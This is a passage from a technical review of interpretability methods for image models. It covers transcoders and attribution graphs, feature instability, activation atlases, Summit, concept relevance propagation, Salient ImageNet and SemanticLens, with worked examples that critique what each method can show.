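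Combining contributions with pictures exposed more than 220 cases in which a feature mattered unexpectedly. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others involved text in the image. In a skin cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP, two influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so redness evidently made the classifier more likely to label a lesion harmless.

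The researchers then trained a new classifier with random changes along the direction of the red feature. Adding red lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points instead of 21. This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers could use the feature to predict a fault and to reduce it. However, this is only one feature in one classifier, and a red background is easier to recognise and manipulate than most concepts.

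*Beyond Semantics* (2026) adds that CLIP features with clear meanings can still differ in what it calls information scope, a difference that a single crop would not show. It measures information scope with a score for how much a feature depends on context.

### Transcoders and chains of features

Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's activations but not how the next calculation turns them into new ones. A transcoder describes that calculation for one part of a transformer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position's vector separately. It learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input through a small number of active features. Each feature has a set of weights that determines when it is active and a direction that it adds to the output. A feature's pictures are again the examples that activate it most.

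*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features were easier to explain than sparse autoencoder features. That comparison used language models, and another language model wrote the explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, we can calculate how much one feature contributed to a later one. We fix the attention pattern and the normalisation at their values for the current input, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. The contribution is then the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the effect of its direction on the later feature. Linking many of these contributions gives an attribution graph, a more detailed version of the drill-down display in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

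In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied this to Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 layers, with 48 active features per position, and added the reconstruction errors to the graph as separate nodes. Experts then grouped features that seemed to have the same function. To show what an image feature responded to, the researchers added heatmaps of the model's attention, but these sometimes missed the relevant region.

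In one test, the model completed the phrase "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated the ones for Earth, the later features and the answer became related to Earth. Features combining visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20.

These results show that the features can control the answer, but the researchers ran their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the effects by inspection. They also saw many nearly identical visual features in the graphs, which makes it harder to tell how much any one of them mattered. Reading the graphs is also slow. Calculating one graph took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, but finding examples for about 1,000 of its features took 20 hours.

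In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) give more numerical evidence from FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images from text in four steps, starting from noise. They trained transcoders for the model's separate image and text streams. One test used objects with a usual colour. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often drew a red one.

They suppressed a feature that was active on red regions, along with three other features. The choice of those three varied. An annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them. Each row covers eight prompts with 30 images per prompt, and the values are percentages.

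| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Plus the three most specific to the prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph's 5.4-point advantage in colour over the next best choice was not statistically significant, though the graph did destroy fewer objects. The comparison slightly favours the graph, because the researchers had already shown that its features worked on three of the eight prompts. On the prompt for a blue strawberry, suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 images. The interventions were also extreme, since they multiplied each feature's activation by −80. They show that the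 features can change the image, but not how much the features contributed to the original one.

In the graphs Mazur and colleagues report, other features accounted for 46% of the total attribution for features in the image stream, and error terms, which the graphs leave unexplained, accounted for 30%. The original image and text inputs supplied 12%, and the program had discarded the rest to keep the graph small. For features in the text stream, other features accounted for 84%. Pictures of features therefore covered less than half of the attribution in the visual part of the model, where pictures would be most natural. Each graph also explains only one feature at one step, not the finished image.

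### Features that change between training runs

A neuron is part of the network, so two people who build a dictionary of neurons for the same network get the same entries. But learned features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained, and two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn quite different features.

*Aligned Training* (2026) measures how well the features of two autoencoders agree by finding, for each feature in one, the feature in the other with the most similar direction. The average similarity is 1 if every feature has an exact match. A modified training method improved the agreement on the language model Gemma 2 2B. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined evidence that another proposed solution, the archetypal autoencoder, makes features much more stable. It found that the runs being compared had started with identical features,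 so their similarity at the end did not show that training leads to the same result. The two papers come from overlapping research groups, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Instability can change an explanation even if both autoencoders reproduce the activations perfectly. Suppose two channels have activations (3, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1). One autoencoder learns the two channels as its features, and the other learns the two diagonal directions between them.

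| Training run | Feature directions | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| Second | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2 and 3 | 5 |

In the first run, one feature supports the class and the other opposes it, but in the second run both support it. Both calculations are correct, though only the total is the same.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they compared a large number of training runs. Features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, but many belonged to small groups of directions that were divided up differently from run to run. In the example above, the plane containing both features is stable although the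 features are not.

For a semantic dictionary, this suggests training several autoencoders and keeping separate entries only for features that reappear across them. If only a group of directions is stable, the dictionary can give the group's total contribution, but it would need several pictures to show what the group responds to.

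## How an activation atlas is built

A semantic dictionary describes one photograph at a time, whether its entries are channels, groups or learned features. An activation atlas shows the combinations of channels that are common across many photographs. A picture of every channel would also give an overview, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares this to studying the 26 letters of English without seeing how they form words.

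The atlas adapts a map Andrej Karpathy made in 2014, which placed photographs near each other if a network responded to them similarly. A reader of that map has to guess what neighbouring photographs have in common. The atlas keeps the arrangement but replaces the photographs with images synthesised from averaged activations.

### The steps

To build an atlas of one layer, a program does the following:

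1. Run one million photographs, chosen at random from the ImageNet training set, through the network.
2. Pick one random position in each photograph, away from the edges, and save the activation vector there.
3. Calculate how much each saved vector contributed to each of the 1,000 classes.
4. Project the vectors onto a plane with UMAP or t-SNE, two methods that place similar vectors near each other.
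5. Lay a grid over the plane and average the activation vectors in each cell.
6. Synthesise an image for each average.
7. Average the contributions in each cell and label the cell with the class that has the highest average.
8. Optionally, draw a cell larger if more vectors landed in it.

Mixed4c has 14 × 14 positions for each photograph, of which 144 are not on the edge. The program saves one vector of 512 activations from each photograph, so the sample contains about 0.5% of the layer's activation vectors but draws on a million photographs. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often sufficient. The whole process takes from several minutes to several hours.

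Step 3 computes the contributions as activation times gradient, summed over the channels at the chosen position. Step 6 uses the angle-weighted objective for synthesis.

*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method with the Lucid library, gives more exact settings. It takes 100,000 vectors from mixed4c, uses a 20 × 20 grid and leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank. It then optimises the pictures for 512 steps. The notebook does not calculate contributions, so its atlas has no class labels.

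Two of the notebook's settings affect what the averages mean. The first makes UMAP compare vectors by angle and ignore their length, so weak and strong responses to the same thing are placed near each other, and the strong ones count for more in the average. The second moves outliers to the edge of the map. This keeps a few outliers from squeezing everything else into the middle, but it can put unrelated ones in the same edge cell, and so in the same average.

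Later atlases use much the same method. For example, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses t-SNE and averaging over grid cells to build an atlas of a transformer for pathology images.

### What the projection preserves

A flat map cannot preserve all the distances between vectors of 512 numbers. For example, the 512 vectors that have an activation of 1 in one channel and 0 in the rest are all equally far from each other, but a plane can fit at most three points that are all equally far apart.

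UMAP and t-SNE therefore prioritise keeping close neighbours together. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours in the original space (the notebook uses 20) and then moves the points around the plane. Linked points attract each other, and randomly chosen pairs repel each other. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour. It does this in both the original space and the plane, and moves the points in the plane until the two sets of probabilities are as similar as it can make them. It penalises separating close neighbours much more heavily than getting the distance between remote points wrong.

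Pictures close together in an atlas usually represent similar activation vectors, but the distance between pictures that are far apart is a much less reliable guide to how different their vectors are. If fruit lies between animals and people on the map, the network's activation vectors for fruit don't necessarily lie between those for animals and people.

Both methods also measure closeness relative to how crowded each point's surroundings are, so a tight cluster can spread out on the map and a loose one can shrink. The size of a cell shows how many sampled vectors landed there, but that number depends partly on this distortion, so it is only a rough guide to how common a feature is.

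Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) point out in *TopoAct* that averaging nearby points on the flat map can introduce errors where the projection has distorted neighbourhoods. Suppose two photographs produce the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), which land in the same cell. Their average is (2, 2), with both channels active at half strength. The program would then draw a combination that neither photograph produced.

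### Why a picture and its label can disagree

A cell's picture shows the average of its activation vectors, while its label comes from the average of those vectors' contributions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* defines the label inconsistently. In the caption of its opening atlas, the label is the effect of the average activation vector, but in its account of the method, the label is the average of the individual vectors' contributions. These two calculations can give different answers, as this invented cell with two activation vectors shows.

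| | Activation vector | Gradient for the class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Another photograph | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Average | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 |

Each vector contributed 2 to the class, so the label is based on an average contribution of 2. But the picture shows (1, 1), and multiplying that vector by the average gradient gives 0, so by the caption's description the cell would not support the class at all.

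In general, with h for the activation vector and g for the gradient,

average of h·g = (average h)·(average g) + Σₖ cov(hₖ, gₖ)

The covariance of channel k, cov(hₖ, gₖ), is positive if the channel tends to be more active in the photographs where its gradient is higher. In the example, each channel has a covariance of 1, which accounts for the missing 2.

The extra term is zero if the gradient is the same for every photograph, as it is at mixed5b, so the caption and the method agree exactly there. It is also zero if all the vectors in a cell are identical, so in earlier layers the gap between caption and method should be smallest in cells whose vectors are most alike. The example is extreme because it puts (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the same cell, and a good projection would keep them apart.

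A cell's label can also mislead when one vector dominates the average. Suppose nine vectors in a cell each contribute 0.1 to "sandbar" and nothing to "starfish", while a tenth contributes 2 to "starfish" and nothing to "sandbar". The averages are 0.09 for "sandbar" and 0.2 for "starfish", so the label is "starfish", although nine of the ten vectors support "sandbar". Contributions can also cancel. If a texture adds 3 to a class in half of its photographs and subtracts 3 in the other half, its average contribution is 0. Carter and colleagues interpret the average as what a cell tends to support across contexts, but it can hide large effects in particular photographs.

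There is some evidence that the individual contributions are reasonable. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) summed activation times gradient over whole layers of several models and compared the totals with 20 randomly chosen logits on ImageNet's validation photographs. The correlation was nearly perfect for most hidden layers but fell sharply when they used the pixels instead. This supports using the method on hidden layers. It gives weaker support for the labels, because an atlas uses the contributions of single positions, and the total can be correct even if the credit is divided wrongly among them.

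The published method also has no step that runs each synthesised picture through the network to test whether it supports its label. Hamblin and colleagues include such a step in their Feature Attribution Atlas, which maps the different ways photographs excite or inhibit a single feature. They start with 100,000 training photographs and keep the 10,000 in which earlier channels had the largest effects on the feature. UMAP then arranges these photographs by the earlier channels' contributions instead of their activations. For each grid cell, the program averages the contributions and synthesises a picture from their absolute values, so that both exciting and inhibiting influences can appear.

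Finally, the program runs the picture back through the network and colours its border according to how strongly the feature responds to that picture. Some regions of the atlas for channel 9 of mixed3b combined exciting and inhibiting patterns, and the channel responded only moderately there. An atlas of this kind covers only one feature, so an overview of mixed4c would need hundreds of them.

### From textures to objects

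The atlas of mixed4c, about halfway through InceptionV1, has animal heads in its top left corner, mostly generic eyes, noses and fur, not particular species. Below these are the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then bare ground with labels such as "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant". The bare ground is followed by beaches and open water. The opposite side has text, with labels such as "menu" and "book jacket", and people above the text. Round fruit is arranged mostly by colour.

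A label names a class that the patch supports, which need not be what the picture shows. In the water region, the labels include "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", but the pictures contain no animals. Few ImageNet classes are for people, so pictures of people have labels for things they use, wear or do, such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball".

Atlases of later layers show more specific features. For "cabbage", the relevant pictures at mixed3b are textures that could belong to many things. At mixed4c they are clearly leaves, but of no particular plant, and at mixed5b the leaves curve into balls. The layout also changes. Mixed4a has a vague region for mammals, and by mixed4b animals and people have separated, with some fruit and food between them. In mixed4c and later layers, the regions divide into narrower "peninsulas".

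Features also combine. At mixed4c, sand and water occupy different parts of the map, and both support "sandbar". At mixed5b, a single picture contains both. A position at mixed5b depends on a larger area of the photograph, so it can include the sand along with the water around it. However, averaging separate sand and water vectors could produce a similar picture, so one would need to check the individual vectors in the cell to establish that the network had combined the two.

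Carter and colleagues also trace paths across the map of mixed4c. Along one path the fruit changes in size and number, and along another a single person becomes a crowd. A path through the plants runs from sharp to blurred. The network might use blur to judge size, since close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurred backgrounds. They drew these paths after seeing the map, and they caution that a smooth path on the plane may not be smooth in the original space. The paths are better treated as ideas to test than as evidence that the network measures crowd size or blur.

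### Atlases for a single class

A full atlas is crowded, and only a small part of it matters for any one class. The simplest remedy is to keep the layout and fade each picture more the less it contributes to that class. For "fireboat", this leaves separate areas of windows, cranes and water visible in the atlas of layer mixed4d. This shows where these features lie relative to everything else the layer responds to, but they take up little of the map.

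A class activation atlas keeps only the activation vectors relevant to one class before the projection, so they spread out over the whole map. Carter and colleagues usually got better results with t-SNE than with UMAP for these atlases, perhaps because the data were much sparser.

The result depends on how the program selects vectors for the class. Filtering by rank keeps a vector if the class is the one it contributes to most, however small the contribution. Filtering by magnitude keeps a vector if its contribution to the class is large, even if it contributes more to another class. The table applies both filters to invented contributions for "snorkel", with a magnitude threshold of 1.

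| Activation vector | Contribution to "snorkel" | Highest contribution to another class | Filter by rank | Filter by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 3.0 | 1.0 | Keep | Keep |
| Open water | 0.3 | 0.2 | Keep | Remove |
| Fish | 2.0 | 5.0 | Remove | Keep |

An atlas filtered by rank can show weak background features as prominently as a mask, while omitting fish that raise the score considerably. Filtering by magnitude keeps the fish, but someone has to choose a threshold, and many of the pictures may be more typical of other classes. The windows at mixed4d contribute strongly to "fireboat" but even more to "streetcar", so a "fireboat" atlas filtered by rank would omit them. Filtering by magnitude is therefore better for finding everything that raises a class's score. Both filters leave out evidence against the class, although the online explorer at Distill has a setting for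 negative influence.

In Google's blog post *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy and wooded backgrounds. The "ibex" atlas includes horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. The "artichoke" atlas shows the vegetable's texture at many sizes and some purple flowers, presumably its blossoms. Each atlas shows surroundings or a related object beside the animal or vegetable itself, which a list of correctly labelled photographs would not reveal. The atlas for "great white shark" contains something resembling a baseball, which led to a test with a patch of a real baseball.

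To compare two classes, such as "snorkel" and "scuba diver", Carter and colleagues set each picture's horizontal position by how much more its activations contribute to one class than to the other. They use t-SNE only for the vertical position, to group similar activations. In an ordinary atlas, neither direction has such a fixed meaning.

### Sampling and grid size

An atlas can show only activations that occurred in its sample. The people in the mixed4c atlas have fairly uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the photographs used for training. Rare features are likely to be missing. Suppose an object appears in one photograph in 10,000 and covers 1% of the positions in that photograph. A million photographs would contain it 100 times, and the random choice of positions would select it about once. That one vector would make little difference to the average of a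 cell it shared with many others, and a cell containing only that vector would stay blank in the notebook's atlas.

Because an atlas depends on the images sampled, running a different collection of photographs through the same network would produce an atlas of that collection, showing which learned features are common in it. Carter and colleagues suggest using atlases this way to inspect unfamiliar datasets.

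Choosing a grid size means trading off the broad averages of large cells against the small samples of small cells. The explorer at Distill offers the sizes below. The last column is calculated as if a million vectors were spread evenly over the map. In practice some cells are empty, so the others hold more on average.

| Grid | Cells | Vectors per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 625 |
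| 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 156 |
| 160 × 160 | 25,600 | 39 |
| 320 × 320 | 102,400 | 10 |

Large cells can average away an important feature, much as wide bars in a histogram can hide a narrow peak. In small cells, a few unusual vectors can determine both the picture and the label. Some of the published atlases switch to a finer grid as the reader zooms in, so the reader can check whether a feature appears at several cell sizes.

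UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps of the same vectors, and so can different settings of either method. The notebook does not fix the random seed for UMAP, so running it twice can also give different layouts. A region that appears in only one layout may be an artifact of the projection.

### Clustering in the original space

Clustering the vectors in their original space would avoid averaging vectors that are close only on the flat map. K-means, for example, divides them into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own average. Carter and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and tried k-means, an angle-based version of it, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups. They rejected all three because the resulting pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret.

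They also wanted readers to be able to zoom into the atlas. A finer grid divides each cell into smaller cells in the same place, whereas k-means with more clusters may divide the vectors quite differently. This argument is convincing, but the one about appearance is weaker because the authors judged the pictures subjectively and report no measurements. A clearer picture is also not necessarily a more accurate summary of the activations.

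Rathore and colleagues return to clustering but also show how the clusters are connected. Their program, TopoAct, groups activation vectors into overlapping ranges of length, then uses DBSCAN to find clusters within each range in the original space. Because the ranges overlap, one vector can belong to two clusters. TopoAct links any clusters that share a vector, which produces a network instead of a grid.

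The links can form loops and branches, which UMAP and t-SNE may not show. A branch may mark the place where the activations for two classes, such as deer and horses, begin to separate. TopoAct draws pictures for individual vectors in a cluster as well as for their average, so a reader can check whether the average represents them. This addresses the problem of averaging on a distorted map better than the original atlas does. But the result still depends on the user's choices for the number of ranges, how much they overlap and how dense a cluster must be.

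### Combinations, layers and models

An atlas does not show how its features could combine. A patch with windows above water has a single activation vector, so it gets one place on the map even if it resembles both the window region and the water region. The atlas does not show which channels make up the average, and it cannot show combinations absent from the sample. Carter and colleagues thought matrix factorisation might help recover some of this structure but had not found a way to make it work.

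Atlases of different layers have unrelated layouts because the program projects each layer separately. Fur may be at the top of one map and on the right of the next. Carter and colleagues therefore had to match regions by eye to describe how mammals divide into narrower groups from mixed4a to mixed4e. They also consider atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve models, because the unrelated layouts make it hard to learn anything from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

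Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, compared atlases of two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in the layer before the output and the other with 2,048. Both were right 99.0% of the time. Having only ten classes made the comparison easier, because the researchers could colour the points by digit and use the colours as landmarks instead of aligning the maps. The wide network's atlas had separate areas for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar, and the narrow network's did not. On small colour photographs, the wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

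Pictures of single neurons were less readable in the wide networks, so a dictionary of neurons would have made these networks look harder to understand. But the atlas showed that combinations of their neurons carried clear information.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari then tested whether wider networks held more usable information. They trained networks of different widths to recognise how far a digit had been shifted sideways, and afterwards retrained only the last layer to recognise the digit itself. Width made almost no difference to accuracy on the original task, but the wider networks did much better on the new one. Accuracy on the new task rose fastest until the layers were as wide as the 784-pixel input, so some of the gain came from removing a bottleneck. The experiment supports the general difference the atlases suggested, but it did not test any particular region, such as the one for 7s with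 a crossbar.

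## What the pairings say about one image, a class and the whole model

Semantic dictionaries and activation atlases both pair a picture with a number, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one photograph for a claim about the model. For example, if a channel's picture looks like rippling water, a reader might say that the channel raised the "fireboat" logit on one photograph, that it usually supports "fireboat", or that the model represents water. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

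| Scope | Claim | Tool that bears on it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | The water channel raised the "fireboat" logit here | Semantic dictionary with contributions | The contribution on this photograph, ideally checked by silencing the channel |
| A class | The water channel usually supports "fireboat" | Contributions or counts collected over a class | Contributions on many fireboat photographs, including how much they vary |
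| The whole model | The model represents water | Pictures of channels, activation atlas | Strong responses to water and weak responses to other things, in photographs of every kind |

### Where the steps fail

Suppose the water channel contributes 2 to "fireboat" on eight photographs of fireboats and −3 on two others. Its average contribution is 1, so it supports the class overall. But it counts against the right answer on two of the photographs, and the average would mislead anyone trying to find out why the model got one of those wrong.

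Generalizing from a few photographs to the class is also risky. A reader who picked three of the ten at random would see only positive contributions 47% of the time, and might then conclude that water always helps. The average should therefore be reported with the share of photographs with a positive contribution, which is 80% here.

Whether a channel can support a class in one photograph and oppose it in another depends on the layer. At mixed5b, a channel's weight for each class is fixed, so its contribution can vary in size between photographs but not in sign. At mixed4d, the sign can also change, depending on the rest of the photograph.

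A claim about the whole model needs photographs from outside the class. Most photographs of fireboats contain water, sky and a horizon, so they can't show which of these the channel responds to. Photographs of lakes without boats and of blue walls would help to show which one it is. Even if the channel responds only to water, the model may not use it to recognise fireboats. A model without a water channel may still represent water through a combination of channels.

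### Windows, crane and water

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* summarizes the regions that support "fireboat" at mixed4d as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'". The window region supports "streetcar" even more, so it is labeled "streetcar" even though it also supports "fireboat". The two classes differ mostly in their surroundings, with water around fireboats and buildings around streetcars.

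Invented numbers show how windows can help a fireboat win although they favour the streetcar.

| Feature | Contribution to "fireboat" | Contribution to "streetcar" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | 3 |
| Crane | 1.5 | 0 |
| Water | 2 | −1 |
| Buildings | −0.5 | 2 |

A photograph with windows, a crane and water scores 5.5 for "fireboat" and 2 for "streetcar". A photograph with windows and buildings scores 1.5 for "fireboat" and 5 for "streetcar". The windows contribute the same amounts in both photographs, and the other features determine which class scores higher.

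The atlas alone can't establish that the model combines the features in the published equation to recognise a fireboat. It samples only one position from each photograph, so it doesn't record which features occurred together. A crane and a row of windows could each support "fireboat" without ever appearing in the same picture.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly similar size, so only about one in a thousand of the sampled activation vectors comes from a photograph of a fireboat. The support that the water region gives to "fireboat" is therefore mainly an average over photographs of beaches, lakes and sea animals. Showing that the model recognises fireboats by this combination would require computing the contributions on individual photographs of fireboats. The article does compare its reading with a few such photographs, and says that the regions were picked by hand for brevity.

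### Summit: counting channels over a class

*Summit* starts from the photographs of one class and follows them through the nine main layers of InceptionV1. It counts how often channels are prominent instead of averaging their values, so a few extreme photographs can't dominate the result. For each class, the program does the following:

1. For every photograph, take each channel's largest activation over all positions.
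2. Divide these values by their total within the layer, and record the strongest channels as long as their combined share stays within 3%.
3. For each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, apply the weights that connect them to the earlier channel's activations. The largest value that results is the earlier channel's influence on the later one.
4. For each later channel, record the five earlier channels with the most influence.
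5. Build a graph in which the nodes are channels and each link carries the number of photographs that put it in a top five.
6. Score the nodes with personalised PageRank, run for 100 iterations, and keep the highest-scoring channels in each layer up to 7.5% of the layer's total score.

If the four strongest channels on a photograph hold 1.2%, 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5% of the layer's total, step 2 records only the first three, because adding the fourth would bring their sum to 3.4%.

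PageRank scores a node by how often a random walk along the links reaches it. In the personalised version, the walk sometimes jumps to a new node, and is more likely to land on one with a high starting weight. Here the starting weight is the channel's count from step 2, scaled within its layer. A channel scores well if it is often prominent for the class or has strong links to other channels that are.

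The interface shows a synthesised picture for each surviving channel and can add ten image patches that strongly activate that channel. The result resembles a semantic dictionary for a whole class, with links between the entries. Computing the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, contained channels for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water in the early layers. Channels for fish and scales first appeared at mixed4d, and they covered only the body, not the eyes, face or fins. The patches for one of these channels showed fingers holding fish. The researchers looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a tench.

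They then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no channels for people, many for stripes and quills, and surprisingly few for parts of fish.

The comparison is convincing evidence that InceptionV1 regularly detects hands in photographs of tench. *Summit* goes further and concludes that the model uses people detectors to represent the class. That is plausible, but the counts can't establish it, because the method never uses the class's logit. A hand would excite a hand channel even if that channel didn't raise the score for "tench".

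The researchers ran into this problem with five channels in the first two main layers, including one that responds to the edge of the image. These channels were so active on every kind of photograph that they seemed important for many classes. The researchers removed them and recomputed all the graphs. A channel that is just as irrelevant to the logit but prominent only on photographs of tench would be much harder to notice.

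*Summit* avoids one weakness of the atlas, the unrelated layouts of different layers. For each layer, it also draws a map with one dot per class, arranged by channel counts, and starts the layout from the previous layer's so that a reader can follow a class through the network. "Horsecart" begins near machines such as "harvester" and "snowplow", moves towards "bison" and "ox" in the middle layers, and then returns to the machines.

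### Concept relevance propagation: one channel, several uses

Achtibat and colleagues start from a single decision instead. Their method, concept relevance propagation, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, in which a unit j with relevance R(j) gives each of its inputs i the share

R(i ← j) = R(j) × z(i, j) / z(j)

where z(i, j) is the activation of i times the weight that connects it to j, and z(j) is the sum of these products over all inputs. If j has a relevance of 6 and two inputs supply 3 and 1 of a total of 4, they receive 4.5 and 1.5.

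To make a heatmap for one channel and one class, the program keeps that channel's relevance at the layer under study, sets the relevance of all other channels to zero, and traces what remains back to the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues choose example photographs by the channel's contribution instead of its activation, and call this method relevance maximisation.

In one case, the ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Several channels of a VGG-16 network, including channel 361, were responsible. The photographs that activated these channels most suggested that they responded to white strokes in general, but the photographs in which they contributed most to the model's decision pointed more narrowly to written characters.

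Achtibat and colleagues then looked for other classes to which channel 361 contributed, and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. But the channel also contributed to "puma" at the animal's whiskers and to "spider web" at the web itself. Calling it a watermark detector describes its role for safes but not everything it responds to, and deleting it could remove legitimate evidence for pumas.

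They also silenced the 20 channels with the most relevance in the watermark region, one after another. These channels helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still recognise it without them, so a large contribution on one photograph does not mean the decision depended on it.

In another case, four channels all responded to buttons and keys, in partly overlapping places. On a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance to the correct class, and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a photograph of a laptop, the pattern was almost reversed. The remaining channel mattered little for either class but a great deal for "typewriter keyboard". A method that counts only activations, as *Summit* does, could list all four as features of both classes.

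The example photographs are also biased because they come from the top of a ranking. For the invented water channel, relevance maximisation would pick fireboat photographs where the channel contributed 2 and leave out the two where it contributed −3. The examples therefore show how the channel supports a class in some photographs, but not how often it does so.

### Salient ImageNet: part of the object or not

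If a channel usually supports a class, is it responding to the object or to something that tends to appear beside it? Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, put this question to crowd workers. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning training on images altered to fool it, because the neurons of such networks tend to be easier to interpret. Its last layer before the logits has 2,048 neurons, and they ranked these for each class c by

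importance(j, c) = w(c, j) × (mean activation of neuron j on training photographs that the network labels c)

This is the neuron's average contribution to the logit, and as at mixed5b it involves no approximation.

For each of a class's five highest-ranked neurons, workers saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most among those the model assigned to that class. They also saw heatmaps and versions of the photographs altered to activate the neuron more strongly. The altered versions can show what a neuron responds to when the heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

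The workers also saw a definition of the class and some ordinary examples. Five workers judged whether the neuron's feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious for that class. Otherwise it counted as core. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all of ImageNet.

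| | Original study | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of a class and a neuron | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with five spurious features | 3 | 15 |

About one pair in eight was spurious in the full study. The share was only slightly higher, at 14%, among the original 232 classes, even though several models did especially well or badly on most of them. The classes with no core feature among their top five were "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

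A spurious feature in this sense can still be a good clue. A space bar rarely appears without the rest of a keyboard, so relying on the other keys rarely reduces a network's accuracy, except on photographs where those keys are missing.

Five photographs are a small basis for a claim about a class, so Singla and Feizi ran a second study. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 photographs of the class with the highest activations and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers said that both groups of heatmaps focused on the same thing. This supports the label well for photographs that strongly activate the neuron. But 65 photographs are only 5% of a class, and the study did not check what the neuron responds to in the rest. In the extension to all classes, a similar check succeeded for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones.

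Each label applies to a neuron paired with a class. For instance, a neuron for tree branches is labeled spurious for both "titi", a monkey, and "junco", a bird. The study thus avoids claiming that a neuron has one meaning throughout the model, which is sensible given the whisker and watermark examples.

The list probably misses many spurious features. They were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the top, so a longer list would very likely include more. The workers also couldn't identify features that a heatmap can't highlight, and Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples.

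### SemanticLens: searching and auditing a whole model

Human judgements of this kind take a lot of work when a model has thousands of neurons. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead use a second, CLIP-type model, which turns pictures and text into vectors, with matching ones close together.

For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the photographs that activate it most and uses concept relevance propagation to crop them to the parts that mattered. It then represents the neuron k by

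v(k) = average of F(x) over the neuron's crops x

where F(x) is the vector that the second model gives a crop. On ImageNet, 30 crops were enough for the average to settle.

To search for "watermark", the program turns the word into a vector and ranks the neurons by their cosine similarity to it, minus their similarity to an empty text. It labels neurons the same way from a prepared list of words, leaving a neuron unlabelled if no word matches it better than the empty text. Relevance scores then show which neurons contributed to a given class or decision, so a user can start with a concept, find the neurons that seem to encode it, and trace them to the decisions and training photographs connected to them.

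In a ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained for longer, a search for "person" found neurons that seemed to respond to hijabs and to dark skin. The dark-skin neuron also contributed to "steel drum". Over a hundred neurons were related to dogs, but no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Dreyer and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the model's knowledge, which goes a little too far, because several neurons together could distinguish an Angus even if none does so alone.

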